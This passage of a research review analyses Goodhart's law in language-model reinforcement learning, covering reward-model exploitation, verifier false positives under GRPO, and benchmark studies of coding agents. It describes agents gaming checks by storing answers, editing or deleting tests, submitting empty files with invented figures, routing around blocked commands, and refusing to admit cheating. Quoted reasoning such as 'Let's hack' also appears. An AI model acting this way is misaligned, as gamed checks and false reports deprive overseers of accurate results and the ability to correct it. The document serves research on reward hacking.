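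The two common remedies in the last rows both lowered the win rate. The length penalty cut the average answer to 152 tokens, but a larger share of the remaining gain was rent, so the extra length had evidently included some useful content. Using the lower of two proxy scores should help if their errors are independent, and it did halve the rent share. But the resulting answers averaged 728 tokens, and the outside judges liked them less than those from ordinary training. This remedy therefore helped as measured by the gold reward, but not according to these judges.

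### Which category fits these errors?

The bias of a designer's next reward model may well be a matter of luck. The two proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, yet one rewarded invention and the other evasion. The experiment doesn't show whether the model family caused the difference, because these runs included only one proxy of each kind, trained on different amounts of data. But after training, a reward model's preferences are the same for every response it scores, so drawing more responses doesn't average them out, and a policy can learn them over hundreds of updates.

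The errors are therefore closer to the ignored additional cause, in which the score depends on something besides the true goal, than to independent noise. Formatting also meets the stricter test for causal Goodhart, because the rewrites were an intervention. Removing the formatting while keeping the words lowered the proxy score by more than it lowered the gold reward, so part of formatting's effect on the score did not come through quality.

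Fabrication resembles the example of handing out exam answers. People who know a subject tend to give names, dates and figures, so specific detail is normally a sign of knowledge. A reward model that can't check facts has to rely on such signs, and a policy can learn to produce the detail without the knowledge. Directions for looking something up can also be mistaken for care.

### The best case for the regressional label

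Even so, gold reward, the measure of true quality, ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak in all four combinations of policy and proxy. Length and the eight rewriting rules together explain at most about half of the added rent, and ordinary noise may account for some of the rest.

Best-of-n fits the regressional model even better. The proxies' scores correlated with the gold reward at about 0.71. At that correlation, the bell-curve model predicts that 29 per cent of any gain in proxy score will be rent on standardised scales, however strong the selection. Wang, Du and colleagues measured 24 to 37 per cent at 4 nats for the same four combinations, and found that gold reward did not rise and then fall with up to 256 draws.

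Reinforcement learning does not follow this pattern. In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the rent share grew from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600. Formatting contributed no rent under best-of-n and became a major source only as training went on. A plausible explanation is that best-of-n searches separately for each prompt and can exploit one-off errors, while a trained policy applies the same learned behaviour to new prompts and so mostly exploits errors that recur. However, the trained policies had also moved much further, by 112 to 261 nats compared with at most 4.5 for best-of-n, and this distance alone may explain part of the difference.

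The levelling off fits the bell-curve model poorly, because true quality in that model keeps rising with the score. Independent error with an exponential tail would produce a plateau, but so would causal Goodhart.

The plateau may also come more from the training setup than from the error. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. With a penalty a fifth as strong as usual, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties stronger than usual. This evidence is weak because it comes from single runs, and some runs with the usual penalty lost more than 0.067. But if they are right, we can infer little from a mild outcome about whether the underlying error is random, because a penalty can also stop the policy before a systematic error does more damage.

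An average can also hide a severe failure on one kind of prompt. The Llama policy that almost stopped answering factual questions correctly is one of the four whose gold reward levelled off. The prompts used to measure that reward were mostly of other kinds, so the failure hardly affected the average.

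## What does Goodhart's law look like when the reward is pass or fail?

With a learned reward model, some other response can usually score higher, so optimisation can keep moving towards more extreme scores. A verifier gives only 1 or 0. A Fibonacci function with three stored answers scores 1, and so does one that computes the sequence. Because an honest solution already gets the highest score, if hard gaming is a case of extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and true goal must break down among unusual outputs rather than at extreme scores.

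The regressional model needs adjusting too. Let V be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose for now that the verifier accepts every right output. The error X = U − V is then 1 for a false positive and 0 for everything else. It can't be independent of V, because it is always 0 when the output is right. But Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for correlated error still applies. If a fraction g of the outputs to a task are right and a fraction h are false positives, the covariance of V and X is −gh, and the slope simplifies to

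g / (g + h)

The slope of true quality on reward is the fraction of passing outputs that are right, or 1 minus the hacked share. It is never negative, so on a single task, selecting outputs that pass can't lower average quality.

### Why the hacked share can stay fixed

The policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty of strength 1/β is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βU(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, exp(βU) is e^β for every accepted output and 1 for every rejected one. Optimisation therefore multiplies the probability of all accepted outputs to a prompt by the same factor. If the starting policy writes ten honest solutions for every false positive, so does the optimised policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive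 this result to explain why training reduces the variety of a model's answers, and small simulations confirmed it.

A similar result holds during training. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for R1, draws a group of responses to each prompt and measures how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealised version with a KL penalty, in which the policy can take on any distribution. After every round, the policy equals the starting policy times a factor that depends only on whether the output passes. The pass rate converges to a value above its starting point. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO also makes false positives more common.

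An invented case shows what a fixed hacked share implies. Half of the tasks are easy, and the starting policy's outputs to them are 50 per cent right and 1 per cent false positives. The other half are hard, with 0.1 per cent right and 1 per cent false positives. The table shows averages over all tasks as β increases:

| Increase in the odds of passing (e^β) | Accepted | Right | False positives | Share of all accepted outputs that are false positives |
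|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 10-fold | 51% | 45% | 5% | 11% |
| 100-fold | 76% | 51% | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000-fold | 96% | 53% | 43% | 45% |
| Without limit | 100% | 54% | 46% | 46% |

In every row, the hacked share is 2 per cent on each easy task and 91 per cent on each hard one, an average of about 46 per cent per task. The pooled share in the last column rises more than tenfold only because the hard tasks supply a growing part of the accepted outputs. Someone who tracked only the pooled share might conclude that the policy was learning to cheat.

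The gain in true quality also levels off. The first 25 points of extra acceptance bring 20 points of correctness, while the remaining 49 bring only 8. This resembles the plateaus seen with learned reward models, but here it happens because the policy has run out of easy tasks to improve on, and the relation between proxy and true goal hasn't changed on any task.

Even so, correctness more than doubles, from 25 to 54 per cent. With the hard tasks unchanged, correctness would end below its starting level at full acceptance only if false positives made up about 59 per cent of the outputs to easy tasks, instead of 2 per cent. Correctness can therefore fall only if something changes the hacked share.

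### What can change the hacked share

The share of false positives stays fixed only if they earn exactly the same reward as honest attempts, so a small difference in reward could change it. Suppose a setup gives partial credit, and a false positive passes every test while an honest attempt passes nine out of ten. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used penalty strength of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output relative to the other by more than 10⁴³.

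The outcome also depends on the KL penalty. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO without one. They group the possible outputs to a task into modes, such as standard ways of solving it, and find that training eventually puts all the probability on whichever correct mode was most common at the start. A common mode turns up in more samples, so it gets more reinforcement. The same argument applies to a false positive that always passes, since it earns the same reward as a correct answer.

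In the invented case, the effect on the easy tasks depends on how the honest solutions are divided into modes. If they all form one mode, the policy collapses to it and the false positives disappear. If they are split evenly among 100 modes of 0.5 per cent each, the policy collapses to a single false-positive mode with 1 per cent, and correctness falls to zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to the training objective itself, and a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

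The formula for the optimum also treats every prompt separately, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit that earns reward on hard tasks can therefore spread to easy ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), work out when this kind of learning increases the hacked share. They assume that the verifier is fixed and accepts every right output (no false negatives), and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward.

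Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right outputs, false positives and rejected outputs. Each is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters makes that group more likely most quickly. With q as the hacked share over all prompts, it grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct ones. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative and tends to increase as false positives become more common, because they contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. If the leakage is negative and large enough, it outweighs the hack bias and the hacked share falls.

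For a single task with one right output, one false positive and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable parameter, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The hacked share then grows only if more than half of the accepted outputs are false positives, which agrees with the winner-take-all result. Shared parameters remove this threshold, so the hacked share can grow even when false positives are rare, if the leakage is positive.

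A growing hacked share doesn't always reduce correctness, because the pass rate grows as well. Suppose the verifier accepts 80 per cent of outputs and 30 per cent of those are false positives. If the pass rate rises by one percentage point and the hacked share stays constant, correctness rises by 0.7 points. Correctness therefore falls only if the hacked share rises by more than about 0.9 points while the pass rate rises by one.

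In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues found that correctness could rise or fall depending on the initial share of false positives among accepted outputs. When that share was 10 per cent, reward and correctness rose together. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout the recorded period.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent right outputs, 30 per cent copied hints and 40 per cent failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were right. If copied hints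 had remained half of the accepted outputs, about half should have been right. The setup made it unusually easy for copying to spread, because it worked on every prompt and the model had already been trained to do it.

### What the verifier's feedback can't reveal

The model's reward rose throughout this failure, so developers would need another way to notice it. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't provide one, even if it contains every prompt, output, score and gradient. Two runs could be identical except that all the accepted outputs are right in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so the policy receives the same updates and the records match. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both runs.

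Knowing that false positives exist doesn't help to identify them. No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without losing correct outputs. If the false positives and the correct outputs among those accepted swapped labels, the same correction would suppress the correct ones. This applies to KL penalties too, since they use only the policy and the verifier.

The proof rules out guarantees that hold for every possible labelling of the accepted outputs. In practice, people often have knowledge that isn't in the verifier's scores. For example, anyone who reads the Fibonacci function with its three stored answers can see that it's wrong, because they know what the function is for.

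Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is really right. Unlike the fines in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, their correction acts on the model's update and not on the reward, in three steps:

1. Find the change to the parameters that most quickly makes the audited false positives less likely.
2. Remove the part of this change that would affect the pass rate.
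3. Add a multiple λ of what remains to the ordinary update.

Every accepted output is either right or a false positive. The correction doesn't change the pass rate, so any probability it takes from false positives goes to right outputs. If λ is large enough to overcome the pressure from the verifier's reward, false positives become less common and right outputs more common.

The proof requires the audits to cover every false positive the policy might produce, but the digit experiment worked with less coverage. In that experiment, 97.2 per cent of outputs to test prompts were right when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2 per cent were right when a random quarter of the accepted outputs were audited.

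The assumption of no false negatives matters more. If the verifier rejects some correct outputs, these can become rarer faster than accepted correct outputs become more common, so overall correctness can fall even while false positives become rarer. Real verifiers often reject correct outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses which found that 38.5 per cent were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

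### The Youden index

Rad and colleagues allow for both kinds of error. They summarise a verifier by its Youden index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

J = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones has J = 0.6. If b is the fraction of outputs that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then under GRPO in their simplest model

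db/dt = −η J b²(1 − b)² / σ

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition, because an arbitrarily small change in the verifier can reverse the final result if it moves J across zero. As long as the sign of J stays the same, its size affects only the speed of learning, and they estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

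The reason is that their verifier makes random errors, which depend only on whether the output is right. Its average reward is

E[U | V] = P(accept | wrong) + J × V

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant and leaves the true goal multiplied by J, plus noise that averages out over many samples. Random verifier errors are therefore close to the mildest form of regressional Goodhart.

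Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards at random while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But noise also lowered the accuracy the model reached within the available training time. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy at J = 0.3 reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for the clean verifier.

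The index is less informative when the verifier accepts the same wrong output every time. In the two-difficulty example, J starts at 0.98 on the easy tasks and 0.99 on the hard ones, so the verifier looks nearly perfect, but 91 per cent of the final outputs to hard tasks are wrong. Optimisation removes the wrong outputs that the verifier rejects and keeps the ones it accepts, so the false-positive rate rises to 100 per cent and J falls to zero. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both rates can drift as the policy changes, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. J measured before training describes the verifier's performance on the starting policy's outputs and may be a poor guide to its performance on later ones.

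### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic verifier errors, such as accepting any output that contains a certain word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid these errors. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, found that common programming mistakes in verifiers produce such errors, since each mistake lets through a recognisable family of wrong outputs.

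To compare the effects, Egashira and colleagues trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models began with about 20 per cent of answers right and reached about 90 per cent with a perfect verifier. The researchers then built one error at a time into the verifier:

| Error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random flips of the reward | Slower learning, similar final level |
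| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off early |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting them on both sides |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

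Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for the word "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for the clean verifier.

False negatives did little lasting damage, even when the verifier initially rejected nearly everything. The Qwen model learned to get around the ban on English by answering in Chinese, and the OLMo model did so by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Once they could get correct answers accepted, both models could improve at the math problems.

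Accuracy under "python" fell far below its starting level, a much larger drop than a fixed hacked share allows. A wrong answer containing the word earns no more than a right answer without it, but training reinforces a policy's habits according to how often they pass. At the start, working through the sum passed about one time in five, while writing "python" passed every time. The word was also equally useful on every prompt, so the habit could spread to all of them.

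Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between "Certainly" and "python" to the behaviour that accompanies each word. After "Certainly", a common way to begin an ordinary answer, the model reasoned mostly correctly. After "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the result. They measure this with the conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing the trigger are, as judged by the perfect verifier. In tests with many three-token triggers, those that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage disappeared before they could do harm.

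The Youden index (J) would have ranked some of these verifiers in the wrong order. A verifier that accepts close answers on only one side of the correct one initially produces fewer false positives than one that accepts them on both sides, so it has a higher J, but the models trained with it were less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models towards systematic over- or underestimation.

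Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was usually enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers.

### What leaky test suites do in practice

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors deliberately. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026), Zhang experimented with errors that occur naturally in a public test suite. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept.

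Zhang trained two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder that differed only in the reward. He rewarded one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Both used GRPO without a KL penalty on the same 250 tasks, with five runs of 400 steps each. He then compared them on 292 other tasks, using the extra tests for both. Before any pilot data existed, he had decided that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would be acceptable.

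The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out performance was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The upper limit of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for this loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin. Two other model families, with 1.3 and 1 billion parameters, also stayed within the margin. The margin is fairly generous, because training improved the main model by only about 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP problems and less than 2 on the others. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain.

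Faults in the extra tests also account for part of the inflation. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the extra tests and found that 47.6 per cent were genuinely wrong, with an interval of 36 to 61 per cent. The rest failed for reasons such as extra tests that rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs. Even so, the original tests rewarded many programs with real bugs.

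The results match the fixed hacked share in two respects. First, the leakiness of each task before training predicted where false positives would occur (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks flagged as leaky beforehand, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 per cent on the others. (These figures count every program that failed the extra tests.) Second, the overall share of false positives hardly changed, from 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 per cent in the last. Runs of 800 steps with the other two model families also showed no growth, although the test in one of them was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

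In the two-difficulty example, the pooled share should rise as hard tasks begin to yield passes, but the rise may take far longer than 400 steps. If only 1.1 per cent of outputs pass, a group of eight has less than a 9 per cent chance of containing a pass, and GRPO learns nothing from a group without one.

Zhang's false positives were systematic, since a given wrong program passed every time. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that they could have caused a plateau or a collapse. They caused neither, probably because no single habit triggered them. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. They looked like real attempts to solve the task, with none of the signs of deliberate test tampering, and the untrained models already made much the same mistakes. A bug that passes the tests for one problem is of little use on the next.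 Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They also note that nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors under GRPO to errors that a policy can exploit.

The leaky suite's effects look more regressional than extremal. The score overstated true quality by a roughly steady amount as optimisation continued, and the policy kept improving. But checking just 16 sampled programs per task could predict where the errors would be, so random noise didn't cause them. Training small models for 400 to 800 steps also can't rule out a later decline, especially if a stronger model found a way of passing that worked on many tasks at once.

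## Which category do special-cased outputs and edited tests belong to?

The false positives in Zhang's experiment mostly looked like real attempts to solve the task. Larger models that can open files and run commands also pass checks without trying to solve the task, for example by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. Three recent studies recorded how often this happens. Most of their results come from models that had finished training, so the checks scored the models without changing them. The results are therefore better evidence of the behavior models learned in training than of how the hacked share changes during it.

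### What models do when they can reach the tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem, a solution template, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could read and change all of these files. The team looked for gaming in three ways:

- They held back up to ten test cases per problem, which a program with stored answers should fail.
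- They flagged any change to the test files.
- They had a language model read the finished program and judge whether it was a real attempt.

People then reviewed the flagged cases. These are the results for the 145 problems with sound tests:

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt that failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
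| Stored answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic program | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Edited tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted tests | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic program might handle small inputs correctly and return 0 for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues count this as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking. The held-back tests missed three of Claude's heuristic programs, because the full set of tests covered the possible inputs poorly. The language-model judge was more reliable. When GPT-5 was the judge, it raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no known case.

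The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. The agents stored answers far more often on these problems. Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Some of the nine were almost impossible to pass honestly.

Some of the counted behaviour gained the agent nothing. The only edited test file was a script that Gemini changed after a failed run, apparently treating it as faulty. Gemini also removed the time limit, but its solution was correct and passed the original script. Hard gaming requires an output that doesn't do the task, so this edit doesn't qualify. The deletions don't qualify either, because they came after the agent had solved the problem and looked like tidying up. Most of Claude's programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests.

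Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on longer jobs that they could complete honestly, such as searching logs or training a small classifier. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty one with invented figures.

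DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 used an exploit in 0.6 per cent of runs (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 2.6), while the interval for R1-Zero was 10.0 to 18.5. This large gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because training on examples may have discouraged exploits in V3 as much as reinforcement learning encouraged them in R1-Zero. Thaman also found higher rates in the more reasoning-focused models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the Claude 4.5 models too, so it doesn't lead to a high rate by itself.

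Thaman then made the honest work harder while leaving the same shortcuts open. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 1.8 per cent. Safeguards such as protecting the grading files and checking each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in how often the models succeeded.

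### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of special-casing that needs no access to files. The model receives descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. Some models instead answered that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. A verifier that only compares the answer with the given labels accepts both.

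To separate them, Helff and colleagues reran the check on a logically equivalent task with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

None of the eight models trained without verifiable rewards took the shortcut on any of the 1,000 tasks. Among the models trained with such rewards, GPT-5 took it 4 times, GPT-5 nano 368 times and OLMo-3.1 32B 13 times, while OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B never took it. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1 32B was trained the same way as OLMo-3 32B, but for longer, which suggests that the shortcut emerged late in training.

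Harder tasks and more computation per answer led to more shortcuts. Of the 498 shortcuts, 458 occurred in the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Comparisons between finished models can't show what caused the difference, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary check, the reward and the score on the renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the other score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Each condition was run only once, but this is the most direct evidence in the three studies that training with a flawed verifier can cause special-casing.

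### Rates for current models

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had low cheating rates in a December 2026 test by Gray Swan, an AI safety firm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming a check. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

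Other tests give higher figures. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of environments that tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A low cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped gaming checks in general.

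### Special-cased outputs

None of these rates shows which Goodhart category the behaviour belongs to. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call Manheim and Garrabrant's categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". They argue that each diagnosis needs evidence of the mechanism, not just a symptom. For hard gaming, that means evidence of how the output passed the check.

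Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes many overfitting failures as a special case of extremal Goodhart, which is a reason to classify special-casing as extremal too. An overfitted model matches the data used to fit it but does badly on new data. The Fibonacci function with three stored values is similarly right on the tested inputs and wrong almost everywhere else.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). With a test suite, the known points are the programs people normally write. If one of those returns the correct Fibonacci numbers for 0, 1 and 10, it almost certainly computes the others correctly too. The designers then extend this trust to every program a policy might produce, including ones no programmer would seriously submit.

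Adding visible tests helps against ordinary overfitting but does little against special-casing. A program that is right on 90 per cent of inputs passes three random tests 73 per cent of the time but 100 of them only about 0.003 per cent of the time. A policy that can read the tests, however, can store 100 answers as easily as three. Hidden tests do help against special-casing, because the policy has no answers to store for them.

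Suppose that the policy never sees the tests, and that training reinforces programs that happen to contain the right values. Training then only selects among programs, and the extremal label fits. Garrabrant makes a similar point about choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how well any of them performs, so causal Goodhart can't arise.

Suppose the policy reads the tests and copies their answers into its program. This closely resembles handing out the exam answers beforehand, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's intermediary form of causal Goodhart. A sound method normally leads to correct outputs, which lead to a pass, but here the policy supplies the outputs without using the method.

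The agents in *EvilGenie* could open the test cases, and the prompts in Helff and colleagues' tasks contained all the labels. Much of the documented special-casing therefore involves causal as well as extremal Goodhart. The training curve in the train experiment doesn't distinguish the two. True performance levelled off while the reward rose, as the intermediary model predicts, but extremal Goodhart can produce the same shape.

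### Edited tests

When tests can be edited, the score is a function U(p, T) of the program p and the set of tests T applied to it. The designers want a program that passes their own tests, T₀, and assume those tests are fixed. Special-casing produces a wrong program for which U(p, T₀) = 1. Editing replaces T₀ with easier tests T₁, so that U(p, T₁) = 1 for a program that may fail T₀.

When the tests have been edited, the program itself may be an honest failed attempt, or even correct, as in Gemini's case. Rerunning the original tests exposes a program that passed only because of the edit, but not stored answers, which pass those tests by design.

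Editing a test is metric manipulation, like a teacher altering grades. It is causal Goodhart if the designers do it, and a cobra effect if an agent working under their incentives does. The mechanism can be the same in both cases, since Manheim and Garrabrant state that a cobra effect can work through any of the causal mechanisms they describe.

The answer is less clear from Garrabrant's original 2017 post. He couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart at the time, because most AI systems weren't acting in environments where it would arise. A coding agent with write access to its own tests seems to be one. But by his account causal Goodhart disappears under selection alone, and test editing doesn't, because best-of-n can pick an output that contains the editing command.

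How to classify an edited test depends on what we count as the thing being selected. If it is the whole output, including its commands, the edit is another unusual, high-scoring output, and selection alone can find it. If only the program is being selected, the edit is an intervention on the tests that measure the program. The second description is more useful because the designers trusted the score on the assumption that the tests would stay as written.

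The common reading of hard gaming as "extremal or adversarial" therefore combines several mechanisms and omits the causal one. This matters most for edited tests, because someone limited to those two labels will probably call an edited test adversarial, and so make a claim about the policy's goals when they only needed to record that it changed the tests.

Classifications based on behaviour don't agree on the boundary either. Thaman puts special-casing and tampering in separate categories. Quan and colleagues group stored answers and modified tests under "evaluation gaming", and reserve "reward tampering" for changes to the code that computes the reward. In their scheme, similar edits can fall into different categories depending on whether the edited file computes the reward.

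### Is the policy an adversary?

The adversarial label has two meanings in this literature. Gao and colleagues use it when the policy "actively manipulates the proxy". Any deliberately edited test meets that description, whatever the policy's goals, so calling the edit adversarial in this sense adds little. Manheim and Garrabrant require an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's, which is a stronger claim and harder to establish.

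One answer is that the policy is part of the designers' own optimiser. The developers choose the reward and the algorithm, and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. If a few early outputs change a test file by accident and earn full reward, later outputs will change it more often, even if nothing in the process has a goal. Gabor and colleagues recall an old program-repair system, based on a genetic algorithm, that was given the task of sorting a list. It produced an empty list, because the check only tested whether the output was in order. Hardly anyone would call this system an adversary. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal Goodhart as "over-optimization mistakes" that should be avoidable, and on this first answer special-casing is the same sort of mistake by the designers.

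The other answer is that a reasoning model does its own search. R1-Zero found its shortcut by reading the checking script during the task. The model is older than the benchmark, so training can't have reinforced that particular exploit. GPT-5 mini also took shortcuts more often when it had more computation for each answer, though its parameters hadn't changed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI report, adds cases in which agents looked for another route after developers blocked the first. For instance, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. An agent following a fixed habit would be more likely to fail than to find a substitute.

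Applied case by case, the two answers lead to these labels:

| Behaviour | Policy as part of the designers' optimiser | Policy as an agent rewarded for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers, written without seeing the tests | Extremal | Non-causal cobra effect |
| Answers copied from the tests or the prompt | Causal (intermediary), often extremal too | Cobra effect |
| Edited tests | Causal (metric manipulation) | Cobra effect |

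(In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects harder and doesn't intervene.)

The right-hand column requires only an agent that has come to pursue U while its designers want V; the agent need not be hostile. Garrabrant's version is stricter, because his adversary must have a further goal that competes with the true goal for resources, and must make high proxy scores coincide with that further goal. One of his examples is an AI that does what people want only until it has enough power to take over, which is very different from passing a coding test by a trick.

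### Reasoning about the grader

The models' written reasoning supports the second answer. Rogero reprints excerpts from OpenAI models' reasoning during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true" and "Let's hack." Thaman found that models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72 per cent of their recorded exploits.

Such passages are good evidence that the model had information about the check and treated passing it as separate from doing the task. They also make an accident unlikely, because a model that writes a bug by mistake doesn't normally also write a plan for getting past the tests.

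Special-cased outputs and edited tests are much weaker evidence about the model's goals. Many of the rationales Thaman quotes sound like ordinary workplace shortcuts. One model looked at a folder of precomputed results because this would be "much more efficient" than scanning the raw logs. It may have misunderstood what the task allowed. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for the results of a 2025 test by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that Rogero reprints. Models gamed the task in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and in 95 per cent when the prompt told them to use only methods the designer probably intended. With "Please do not cheat", the rate was still 80 per cent.

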